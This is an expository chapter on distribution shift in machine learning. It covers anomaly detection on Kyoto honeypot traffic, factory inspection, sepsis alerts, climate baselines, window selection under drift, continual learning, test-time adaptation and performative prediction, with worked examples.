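*RankShift* (2026) reports a detector that ranked anomalies well but had a poor threshold. On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, its AUROC was 0.983, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught only 21% of the anomalies in the later half of the record. That AUROC and detection rate are possible on the same data only if the actual false-alarm rate was below about 2.2%, so the threshold was much stricter on the later data than intended.

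### Ten years of traffic at Kyoto University

Network security is a natural test because computer networks and the attacks on them both change over the years. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) built *AnoShift*, which they believe is the first benchmark for unsupervised anomaly detection under a shift over time. They used Kyoto-2006+, a record of traffic at 348 honeypots in Kyoto University from November 2006 to December 2015. A honeypot is a machine set up to look like an ordinary computer in order to attract attackers. It never requests a connection itself, so almost all the traffic that reaches it is malicious, and 89.5% of the records are anomalies. To obtain normal traffic, the dataset's creators added a separate server that handled mail and domain-name (DNS) requests.

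Each connection has 14 features, such as its duration, the service requested and the number of bytes sent. The researchers trained 11 detectors on normal traffic from 2006 to 2010. They tested the detectors on other traffic from those years, on traffic from 2011 to 2013, and on traffic from 2014 and 2015, keeping each year's proportion of attacks. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for seven of the detectors.

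| Detector | What gives a connection a high score | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Distance from a centre learned by a network | 92.7 | 87.0 | 34.5 |
| Local outlier factor | Fewer close neighbours than its neighbours have | 91.5 | 79.3 | 35.0 |
| Isolation forest | Few random splits needed to isolate it | 86.1 | 75.3 | 27.2 |
| COPOD | Extreme values of its features | 85.6 | 54.2 | 50.4 |
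| BERT | Features that a language-model network fails to guess | 84.5 | 86.1 | 28.2 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 81.0 | 44.1 | 20.0 |
| One-class SVM | Position outside a boundary around normal data | 76.9 | 71.4 | 49.6 |

An AUROC of 27% means that attacks usually get lower anomaly scores than normal connections. COPOD was the best of the 11 detectors on the last two years of data, and it was no better than guessing. Reversing the isolation forest's scores would have raised its AUROC to 73%, but an operator without labels cannot know when to reverse them, and doing so in 2013 would have made a working detector useless.

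To find the reason, Dragoi and colleagues measured the distances between the years' distributions. Normal traffic from 2014 and 2015 was far from the normal traffic used for training, while attacks from those years were close to it. This real traffic shows the same pattern as the last row of the sensor example. They suggest that one root cause was DNS traffic, whose share rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

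Most of the decline came between 2013 and 2014, although the benchmark's designers describe the shift as gradual. On the full data, the BERT detector's AUROC was 86.7% in 2013, 24.1% in 2014 and 38.8% in 2015. The decline before 2014 also depends on how the researchers prepared the data, because they grouped three numerical features, such as the number of bytes, into bins. Without the bins, the isolation forest showed no early decline, scoring 94.4% on the training years and 95.1% on 2011–2013, but it still fell to 32.8% on 2014–2015. COPOD and a similar detector rose to about 60% on those last two years, so scores below chance were common but not universal.

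Training on labelled attacks from the early years did not prevent the collapse. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 99.8% on the training years, 98.6% on 2011–2013 and 38.7% on 2014–2015. The drop points to a concept shift, although a classifier can also misclassify kinds of traffic that were missing from its training data.

According to *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (2019), Kyoto 2006+ contains only a small amount and a narrow range of realistic user behaviour. A change at one server can therefore alter much of what counts as normal in the benchmark, which would be unlikely in a company with thousands of users. The sharp fall shows that a detector can end up below chance, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

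Some evidence comes from other kinds of data. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors that had learned normality from one set of surveillance videos on another set. The AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.61 over 12 pairings of four data sets, and six of the 12 were below 0.5. These were changes of place, so the results show how poorly a standard of normality can transfer but not how quickly it goes out of date.

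### Later results on the Kyoto data

*Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that scored about 62% on traffic from 2014–2015, where ten other detectors scored between 19% and 50%. The method rescales each batch of new traffic by the batch's own mean and spread, and trains a network to place most of the rescaled batch near a common centre.

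The method works only if most of the batch is normal. If 90 values lie near 0 and 10 near 5, their mean is 0.5 and the 10 stand out. With the proportions reversed, the mean is 4.5 and the normal values stand out instead. The researchers tested mixtures with 1% to 20% attacks. The share of attacks in the original record was far higher, so the 62% does not apply to traffic as the honeypots received it.

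They attribute the other detectors' below-chance scores to attackers who deliberately imitate normal traffic. This explanation has different consequences from the growth of DNS traffic, because an attacker who imitates normal traffic will also respond to a new baseline. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, note that the creators of the data never explained the shifts, so both explanations remain conjectures.

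Mousavipour and his co-authors also built a detector that labels new traffic itself and trains on those labels, so analysts don't have to label the traffic. They trained it on traffic from 2007, adapted it to 2011 and tested it on 2011 to 2014. Across all their data sets, they report F1 scores up to 11.7% higher than those of an earlier system. But self-assigned labels are risky after a shift like the one in 2014, because a detector that ranks attacks as more normal than real traffic would train on its own wrong labels.

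The second test used traffic from 2019, 99.35% of which was malicious. To balance the data, artificial normal connections were generated from the few real ones, and the artificial connections made up 98% of the normal examples. The result therefore provides little information about how normal traffic had changed.

### New light on a production line

A change in a factory's camera or lighting can make every product look unusual without making any of them faulty. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested detectors that look for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts in photographs of five kinds of product. For each test image, they chose at random among seven conditions: leaving it unchanged, darkening it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrinking the picture by 5%, 10% or 15%, as if the camera had moved back. The table gives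 the AUROC, in percent, for the original images, for this random mixture, and for the average of the six altered conditions tested separately.

| Detector | Original | Mixed conditions | One altered condition at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 65.7 | 68.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 | 85.6 |
| Classifier trained on artificial faults | 93.2 | 92.5 | 92.8 |

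The first four detectors score an image at least partly by its distance from normal images, and they lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points on the mixture. The two that did best on the original images lost the most.

After a permanent change of lighting, every later image comes from the same condition, so the situation resembles the last column more than the mixture. The owner can then set a new threshold for that condition, which would recover most of SALAD's loss because its scores mainly rise together when the conditions change. CSAD would stay at 75.0%, because it has become worse at telling faulty products from sound ones under the same light, and a new threshold doesn't change how it ranks them. SALAD's figures are also somewhat too favourable, because the researchers had to compute one kind of its input from the unaltered images.

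The classifier in the last row is Efe and Temizel's own. They used an image editor to add faults to photographs of sound products, and trained the classifier on the original and edited photographs. It compares the evidence for a sound product with the evidence for a fault, so a darker picture doesn't necessarily raise the score. They trained the version in the table without darkened or shrunken images. They altered the test images by computer, though, and make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position.

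The correction in *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) is meant to separate the effects of new conditions from those of defects. In a test with real changes, it raised AUROC by 5 points overall and improved the detection of three types of defect, but AUROC for a fourth type fell from 88.9% to 78.0%. Correcting for new conditions can apparently also remove some of the evidence of a defect.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

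Hospitals had the same problem in the spring of 2020, when their mix of patients changed within weeks. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, scores patients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score exceeds a threshold. In April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that they were getting too many.

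Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked this impression in four health systems, using scores from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case, applied the same threshold of 6 to all, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so 9% of patients triggered an alert. Three weeks after the first case, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so 21% did. Two weeks later, the share reached 23%.

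Part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts came from a fall in the number of patients, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. If none of the 3,525 absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The fall in patient numbers does not explain the 410 additional alerts a day, which may have come from a larger number of severely ill patients.

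Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so these alerts may have been false alarms or correct warnings about sicker people. Later evidence suggests that some were correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, examined 431,017 hospital stays in Massachusetts from March 2020 to November 2022. They found sepsis in 28.2% of stays by patients who had tested positive for the coronavirus, and in the first quarter of the study 33.4% of patients with this form of sepsis died. But even a correct alert could lead to the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their procedures for bacterial sepsis.

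The new conditions also changed. By the last quarter of the study, mortality from coronavirus-associated sepsis had fallen to 14.9%, close to the 14.5% for presumed bacterial sepsis. A threshold fitted to outcomes from the spring of 2020 would have been out of date by then.

False alerts are also common outside a pandemic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found six false alerts for every true one at a threshold that caught 62% of cases. Still, switching alerts off may increase deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced an alert system. This average over many systems does not show what happened to patients while one of them was paused.

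### The dilemma of a new baseline

Instead of pausing the alerts, the hospitals could have re-baselined, raising the threshold until 9% of patients triggered an alert again. With 6,634 patients, this would have produced about 620 alerts a day instead of 1,363. Staff could have managed that workload, but they would have received no alert for more than half of the patients above the old threshold, in weeks when the average patient was sicker. Re-baselining can reduce alarms to a number people can handle, but it can also classify a harmful state as normal.

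Some detectors reset their baseline automatically. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores in the current test data. A sensor's owner who did this could flag the highest 14 readings every day, whether there were no faults or a thousand.

Re-baselining also requires recent data that are mostly free of faults. Suppose the sensor's owner computes the new threshold as the mean plus three standard deviations of recent readings, and some of those readings are faulty. In the table, the normal mean is zero and faults again lie five standard deviations above it.

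| Faulty share of the new reference data | New threshold | Later faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 98% |
| 2% | 3.8 | 89% |
| 5% | 4.7 | 62% |
| 10% | 5.9 | 18% |

The faults inflate the mean and the standard deviation, which hides later faults of the same kind. A threshold based on the median and the median deviation still catches about 92% of faults at 10% contamination. It doesn't work when faults are the majority, as in the Kyoto record, where the median connection is an attack.

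A moving reference can miss a slow trend, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the sensor's baseline moves a tenth of the way towards the latest average every day, and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the baseline. An attacker then raises the readings by 0.01 standard deviations a day. The baseline ends up trailing the average reading by about 0.1 standard deviations, and alarms increase from 14 to 19 a day, a difference that could be chance on any single day. After a year the readings have risen by 3.65 standard deviations, and the original threshold would give about 7,400 alarms a day.

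### Two baselines for the climate

Meteorologists face a similar choice when they call a month warm or wet, and they have settled on keeping two baselines. A climate normal is an average over 30 years, which is long enough to smooth out natural variation. Under the old rules, weather services updated the normals only every 30 years, so 1961–1990 was to remain the standard until 2021, when its midpoint would have been 45 years in the past.

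In 2015, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) switched to updating its 30-year climate normals every ten years, for example from 1981–2010 to 1991–2020. It kept 1961–1990 as a fixed reference period for assessing long-term change. WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* explains that the recent normals are for practical decisions, such as forecasting peak energy demand or choosing crops. Scientific American's *Global warming requires a more frequent rethink of normal weather* reports the concern that a government planning flood defences from the 1961–1990 averages could be misled.

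The size of an anomaly depends on the baseline. January 2021 was 0.43°C above the 1981–2010 average but only 0.24°C above the 1991–2020 average, according to TEXMIN's *Change of reference period for climate data*. If temperatures rose steadily by 0.2°C a decade, anomalies measured against a baseline updated every ten years would stay between 0.3°C and 0.5°C. Anomalies measured against a fixed baseline would include all the warming since the baseline period.

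Using more than one baseline causes confusion unless everyone agrees when to use each. PreventionWeb's *Scientists urge more frequent updates* reports that before the change, weather services and researchers used different periods and produced inconsistent comparisons. WMO also uses a third baseline, 1850–1900, for the Paris Agreement's temperature targets. Meteorological Technology International's *WMO releases global update of climate data sets* puts 2022 at about 1.15°C above that baseline.

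### Two baselines outside climatology

Climatology is a favourable case because a thermometer reading means the same under every baseline, nobody manipulates the weather to avoid an alarm, and planners have separate evidence about how heat or flooding affects crops and buildings.

The sensor's owner could copy the arrangement by using the recent baseline for alarms on single readings and comparing each day's average with the fixed baseline. An average of 10,000 readings has a standard error of 0.01, so if nothing else moves the average, the slow attack would be detectable within about a week. A harmless drift of the same size would be equally detectable, so someone would have to find the cause. After a harmless shift, the owner would also have to replace the fixed baseline.

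The hospitals could have applied two thresholds to the same score. A fixed threshold would have shown managers that the share of high-risk patients had more than doubled. Nurses could have used another, based on recent data, to help decide whom to see first. Neither threshold could show which alerts were right, and a hospital that can attend to only 620 patients would still have to accept the risk to the others.

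A factory can check a new baseline before adopting it. Engineers can photograph known sound and faulty products under the new lights, then measure how many faults the detector catches. They would probably find that a new threshold is enough for SALAD, but that with CSAD they have to restore the old lighting or replace the detector.

Neither the old baseline nor a new one works for the 2014 Kyoto traffic. Most detectors that used the old baseline ranked attacks as more normal than real normal traffic, and a new baseline computed from unfiltered recent traffic would mostly describe attacks. An operator would therefore need analysts to label a sample of current connections, which is the work that automatic re-baselining was supposed to avoid.

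## Adapting to the new regime: how much of the past to keep

After a shift, the owner of a model usually has a few labelled cases from the new conditions and many from the old ones. The old cases describe a process that has changed, but a model fitted to a handful of new cases mostly reflects noise. How much weight to give the old cases depends on how large the shift is compared with the noise in the new data.

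### When old observations stop helping

Suppose the owner wants to estimate the current mean of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1, using m observations from before a shift of size d and n from after it. The average of the new observations alone has an expected squared error of 1/n. The average of all m + n has a smaller variance, 1/(m + n), but the old data pull it away from the new mean by md/(m + n). Its expected squared error is

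m²d²/(m + n)² + 1/(m + n)

This is smaller than 1/n when n(md² − 1) < m. If md² exceeds 1, old data therefore help as long as

n < m/(md² − 1)

With 1,000 old observations, pooling them with the new ones helps only up to about 4 new observations if the shift is 0.5 standard deviations, and up to about 111 if it is 0.1. If the shift is smaller than about 0.03, pooling always helps because md², the number of old observations times the squared shift, is below 1.

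A larger archive barely changes these limits, which approach 1/d² as m grows. When n = 1/d², pooling and discarding the old data work about equally well, and the shift is only one standard error of the new mean, so the new data are not enough to establish reliably whether a shift occurred.

The owner can also give the old average less weight. With the best weight, the 1,000 old observations are worth 1/(d² + 1/m) new ones, which is about 4 at d = 0.5 and 91 at d = 0.1. With four new observations and a shift of 0.5, weighting cuts the squared error from 0.25 to about 0.125. But the best weight depends on d, which the owner can estimate only roughly.

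The limit is higher if most of what the model has learned is still right. Suppose each observation measures ten quantities and only one of the ten means has shifted, by 0.5. Pooling the old and new data gives a lower total squared error until there are about 42 new observations. If the owner knew which mean had shifted, re-estimating only that one would be better still.

These calculations assume that the right prediction for a given input has changed. Under a pure covariate shift it stays the same, so a flexible model can learn from both the old and the new data. In the emergency-call records that Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied, models trained on all the accumulated years performed steadily on recent calls, even though the training data included calls from before the 2014 change of protocol.

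### Steady drift and the length of the window

If the process keeps moving, no single date separates old data from new. The usual approach is to train on the latest n observations, and the problem is then to choose n. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give a bound on the resulting error for a binary classifier. Up to constant factors, it is

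√(k/n) + nD

Here k is the VC dimension, the measure of a model's flexibility used for OOD detection, and D is the most that the distribution can change from one observation to the next. The first term is noise, which shrinks as the window grows. The second is the error from outdated observations. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

n = (k/(4D²))^(1/3)

With k = 10 and D = 0.0001, this is about 630 observations. The table shows the effect of other choices.

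| Observations used | Noise term | Drift term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 315 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 630 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,260 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 6,300 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The unknown constants make 630 only a rough guide, but a window half or twice the best length raises the bound only slightly. A window ten times too long more than triples it. Collecting a longer history does not lower the minimum bound, because the extra observations are out of date. The drift would have to be eight times slower to halve that minimum. Mazzetto and Upfal note that this rate is tight, so no method can beat it in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

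### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

In practice nobody knows D, and with one observation from each moment it is often impossible to estimate. Mazzetto and Upfal avoid estimating it. Their method starts with the latest observation and repeats these steps:

- For every candidate model, compare the average loss on the latest n observations with the average loss on the latest 2n, and find the largest gap.
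- If noise could explain the gap, double n and compare again.
- If the gap is too large for that, stop and train on the latest n.

The method's error is provably within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a very slowly growing term. The constant is large, though. If a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 40%, the gap exceeds the method's limit only after about 12,000 further predictions, assuming standard constants for a single error rate and 95% confidence. ADWIN detected the same jump after about 80. The theorem is therefore better evidence that adaptation is possible in principle than that this version works on short records. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) uses the data to estimate the noise, which tightens the bounds for estimating category frequencies.

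Baby and colleagues compared Mazzetto and Upfal's window method with wavelet denoising, which converts a series into differences between neighbouring stretches of several lengths, sets the small differences to zero and rebuilds the latest value from the rest. They used artificial series of 500 readings and ran each method with the constants recommended by its theory. On a smooth signal that oscillated at a changing speed, the window method had a mean squared error of about 0.51 at every noise level. Two wavelet versions had errors between 0.007 and 0.155 when they were given the noise level. On a signal that jumped between 0 and 1, the methods' errors were closer together. When the methods had to estimate the noise, the window method did better than both wavelet versions at the highest noise level.

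A test on 192 months of apartment sales in Dubai used such estimates to pick a price model each month from ten candidates, trained on windows ranging from one month to the whole record. The choice of method mattered most when recent labelled data were scarce. With 1% of the data reserved for choosing between candidates, the simpler wavelet version had a mean squared error of 0.072, against 0.079 for a rival window method. With 5% reserved, the rival was slightly better, at 0.072 against 0.074.

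### How quickly models age

Before choosing how to adapt a model, its owner needs to know how much worse it will perform if left unchanged. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on data up to a cutoff date and tested them on later data, for six tasks and with 13 training methods. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for predictions of death in hospital, where it gives AUROC. The last column shows the best method for each task, chosen in hindsight.

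| Task | In the training period | Later, ordinary training | Later, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of the sitter in school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Category of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Subject of a scientific paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

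No method was consistently better than ordinary training. The best method differed from task to task, and on the satellite images it was ordinary training. Methods that trained on the years in sequence raised accuracy on paper titles by more than 4 points but lowered it on satellite images by about 10. Yao and colleagues chose data sets in which performance fell substantially, so those falls are not typical of all data.

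Holzinger and Colletti compared architectures on the same collection of portraits. Over time, convolutional networks lost about 14 points, while pretrained image networks with frozen parameters lost 8 to 10. They conclude that the features that separate the classes most sharply in one period are also the first to go out of date. But the best convolutional network was still the most accurate on later portraits, about 8 points ahead of the best frozen one, so choosing the model with the smallest decline would have meant choosing a less accurate one.

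Which models decline most also depends on the training cutoff. Among models trained on portraits up to 1944, frozen networks lost an average of 21 points and convolutional networks lost 17. With training portraits up to 1978, both groups did better on later portraits than on held-out portraits from 1978. A model's decline therefore depends on the years it is tested on as well as on its age.

Tests on Amazon reviews indicate how much accuracy newer training data can recover. One recurrent network, which reads a review word by word to predict its star rating, had an average squared error of 1.07 on later reviews when its training data ended in mid-2014. The error fell to 0.77 with data up to mid-2017 and 0.72 with data up to mid-2020. Part of the gain came from having more data, because the error on held-out reviews from the end of the training period also fell, from 0.79 to 0.63. The later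 models were also tested on fewer years of subsequent reviews.

### Electricity demand in the French lockdown

The spring of 2020 tested adaptation to a sudden break. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, started from a model of the kind that the French electricity company EDF uses. It adds up smooth curves for effects such as temperature and time of year, along with terms for demand one day and one week earlier. They trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019 and then tried several ways of updating it:

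- Fine-tuning starts from the old coefficients and takes 50 to 100 small steps towards a better fit to the new data.
- A Kalman filter keeps the curves fixed and multiplies each by a factor, which it updates after every observation by the same principle as the local-level model. In the static version the factors should stay constant, and in the dynamic version they can move a little each day.
- A filter with a break also allows the factors to jump once, on the first day of the lockdown.
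- The Italian correction applies to the French model the changes that fine-tuning produced in an Italian one. Italy's lockdown had begun a week earlier.

The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Static filter | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Dynamic filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
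| Static filter with a break | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Dynamic filter with a break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Italian correction | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Italian correction, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |

Letting the filter jump once, at the lockdown, made more difference than how fast it adapted the rest of the time. A filter that always adapts fast is less accurate in normal times, and a single jump avoids this. The researchers knew the lockdown date from the news, so the filter didn't have to detect the break.

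The Italian correction was most useful at the start, when there were almost no French data. On the first two days its typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the dynamic filter with a break and 3,005 for the model without updates. From mid-April it was much worse than no update, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. Fine-tuning on French data removed the problem.

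Fine-tuning also shows which part of the old model had gone wrong. The model had learned how demand changes from one day of the week to the next, but during the lockdown every day resembled a Saturday. Fine-tuning changed the coefficients for earlier demand, with the largest fall on Mondays. It hardly changed the temperature and seasonal curves, so most of the eight years of old data remained useful.

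Electricity is a favourable case because the true demand is known almost at once. These forecasts also used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which makes the errors smaller than they would be in practice, though this applies to every method.

### Forgetting the old and failing to learn the new

Many systems need more than one update. Continual training carries on from the current parameters whenever new data arrive, which takes less compute than training from scratch. It can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network becomes bad at old cases because training on new ones changes parameters that its old answers depended on. It can also cause loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new.

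A common remedy for forgetting is to mix stored old cases into the new training data. After a concept shift, some of those cases carry outdated answers. In the loan book, where group A's default rate rose from 2% to 6%, a model fitted to 20% old cases and 80% new ones predicts a rate of 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2% for the group. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data. In tests by Yao and colleagues, it scored 4 points higher than plain continual training on hospital readmissions and about the same or slightly lower on the other five tasks. All six tests used only later data, so they did not measure how well the models retained what they had learned from earlier data.

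*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) studied the other defect, a network's declining ability to learn new tasks. The study used a long sequence of tasks built from ImageNet. In each task, the network had to learn to distinguish two kinds of object using 1,200 training images. The tasks do not get harder, so falling scores on new test images mean the network is learning less well. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, and some did worse.

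In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five classes of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. The researchers kept the old classes in the training data, to separate plasticity from forgetting. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes, so its past training helped. After 40 classes it fell behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

A simulated ant-like robot had to learn to walk while the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. A standard learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse with each one. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Prolonged training can therefore damage a network even if its environment does not change.

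Inside the networks, many units had become almost permanently inactive, others duplicated one another, and the weights had grown. Penalising large weights often helped. Dohare and colleagues also propose continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces one of the least-used units with a new one. The new unit's incoming weights are random and its outgoing weights start at zero, so the replacement barely changes the network's output. The algorithm doesn't consider the unit for replacement until it has had time to learn. In the 100-class experiment, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

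Loss of plasticity matters more for a system that trains continually than for one facing a single permanent shift. Dohare and colleagues say that it may not occur over a small number of tasks. They worked with fairly small networks because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. When there is substantial new data, the usual practice is still to train a new network from scratch on old and new data together, which avoids both loss of plasticity and forgetting but takes more computation.

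### Adapting without labels

All these methods need the true outcomes, but test-time adaptation changes a model using only the inputs it receives in use. The simplest form recomputes the mean and standard deviation used to scale those inputs. If all incomes rise by half, the average applicant's scaled income returns to zero. This is right if the rise is inflation, but if applicants really have become richer, it removes that information from the model's inputs. The method that rescaled each batch of Kyoto traffic worked this way.

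Entropy minimisation goes further and adjusts the parameters to make the predictions more confident. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy H of a two-class prediction with probability p is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model is certain. If p is the logistic function of a score z, p is above 0.5 when z is positive, and the slope of H with respect to z is −zp(1 − p). A step that lowers the entropy therefore increases a positive score and decreases a negative one, which makes the model more confident in the class it already predicted.

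Suppose a factory's model gives sound products a score of −2 and faulty ones +2, half the products are faulty, and the only adjustable parameter is a constant added to every score. If new lighting adds 1 to each score, the scores become −1 and 3. Entropy minimisation then lowers the constant until the scores return to −2 and 2, which fully repairs the model without any labels. If the lighting adds 2.5 instead, the scores become 0.5 and 4.5. Both are positive, so every step of entropy minimisation raises them, and the model ends up calling every product faulty with near certainty. This failure, called collapse, can happen because constant, fully confident predictions have zero entropy, the minimum possible.

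Collapse can happen even without a shift. If 1% of products are faulty, the sound products dominate the average and push the constant down. With the original lighting and a step size of 0.1, the score of a faulty product falls below zero after about 165 updates, and the model then misses every fault. Meanwhile, its average confidence rises, which an owner without labels could mistake for an improvement.

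An owner can limit the damage by making small updates, regularly resetting the model to its original parameters, or penalising any change in the share of products it classifies as faulty. The penalty requires knowing what that share should be, so it fails under label shift. Frequent resets suit a temporary disturbance, but after a permanent one they also undo the model's adaptation to the new conditions. A small labelled sample from those conditions is a safer check than the model's confidence, because it can reveal a collapse.

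### When the model changes the data

Some shifts come from the model's own predictions, an effect that researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk, and higher interest causes more defaults. If the bank predicts a default rate θ, let the actual rate be

a + bθ

With a = 4% and b = 0.5, a prediction of 4% leads to an actual rate of 6%. The bank retrains and predicts 6%, and the rate rises to 7%. After the next retraining, it rises to 7.5%. Each round halves the distance to 8%, where the prediction and the outcome agree.

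If the actual outcome is a + b times the prediction, each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from the stable point, a/(1 − b), by b. Repeated retraining converges if b lies between −1 and 1. If b is greater than 1, predicted and actual risk keep pushing each other up. A negative b occurs when people avoid what the model predicts, as when drivers avoid a road with a forecast delay. If each predicted minute of delay removes 1.2 minutes of actual delay, the forecasts alternate between too high and too low by growing amounts.

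The same argument covers models with many parameters. Let ε be the most that the data move per unit change in the parameters, β the most that the slope of the loss changes per unit movement in the data, and γ the smallest curvature of the loss. A parameter change of size Δ moves the data by at most εΔ and the slope by at most βεΔ, so the best parameters move by at most βεΔ/γ. Retraining therefore converges if

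εβ/γ < 1

This condition assumes exact retraining on the full new distribution and a loss that curves upwards everywhere. Neural networks generally do not have such a loss, so the guarantee does not cover them.

Convergence can also be slow. At b = 0.9, removing nine-tenths of the gap takes 22 rounds, or 22 years if the bank needs a year to learn each round's outcomes. The stable point also may not be good. At 8%, the bank's predictions are correct, but its own pricing causes half the defaults. If it kept charging as if the risk were 4%, its predictions would be too low, but only 6% of borrowers would default.

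### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining makes sense when a process drifts steadily and outcomes arrive promptly. Suppose a model's daily cost rises by €10 for each day since its last training, and each retraining costs €2,000. Retraining every T days then costs an average of 5T + 2,000/T euros a day, which is lowest at T = 20. After a sudden and lasting shift, no such best interval exists, because the benefit comes from the first retraining with enough new data.

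Those data may not exist yet. In the loan book's concept shift, an estimate from new loans alone becomes better than the old 2% once the outcomes of about 35 new loans to group A are known. The bank can make that many loans in a day, but it takes a year to learn all their outcomes. If it retrains every month in the meantime on completed loans, it fits the model to loans made before the shift and gets about 2% every time. Adding the outcomes known so far doesn't solve the problem, because a new loan can default in its second month but counts as repaid only at the end of its term, so the earliest outcomes are all defaults. Tracking missed payments would help this bank more than retraining.

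Adapting to a temporary change can also increase the total error. Suppose a forecaster predicts each day's demand from the average of the previous 30 days, and a disturbance raises demand by 10% for 20 days. Ignoring the disturbance would cause a total error of 200 percentage points. The moving average reduces the error during those 20 days to 137 points, but the disturbed days stay in the window after demand returns to normal and cause another 137, for a total of about 274. If the forecaster had saved a copy of the old model and switched back to it as soon as the disturbance ended, the total would have been 137.

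A stored copy also protects against forgetting, since later training cannot alter it. The owner can run old and new models side by side and give more weight to those that have recently done well, rather than deciding when to switch. Obst and colleagues combined 12 forecasts in this way. One of them treated every day as a Saturday and on its own had a poor error of 6.1% in the first month of lockdown. But it was too low when the others were too high, so including it reduced the combined error from 3.0% to 2.5%. In the following weeks it made the combination very slightly worse. Their data end on 7 June 2020, too early to show how the weights would have responded to a full return to normal.

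The weights need a lower limit for this to work. Suppose the owner weights two models by Bayes' rule, and each day of a 60-day disturbance provides one nat of evidence against the old model. Its weight falls to almost nothing, and after the disturbance it takes 60 days of equally strong evidence in its favor to make the two weights equal again. If the owner never lets a weight fall below 1%, this takes about five days.

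An archived model still needs the inputs it was built for. If a hospital has since replaced its record system, staff must convert the new records into the old format. The regime that returns may also differ from the one the model learned, so the owner should test the model on the first new cases before relying on it.

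## Prediction intervals and confidence after a shift

Until a model has adapted to new conditions, its users need to know how far to trust its predictions. Many models output a measure of uncertainty, such as an interval for tomorrow's demand from a forecasting model or the probability that a classifier's answer is right. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the outcomes, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Builders can measure coverage and calibration only on past cases, whose outcomes they already know.

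### How a 90% interval comes to cover 36% of cases

Suppose a model's forecast errors have a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An interval of ±1.645 around the forecast then covers 90% of true values. If the true values rise by two standard deviations and the forecasts stay the same, coverage falls to

Φ(1.645 − 2) − Φ(−1.645 − 2) = 0.36

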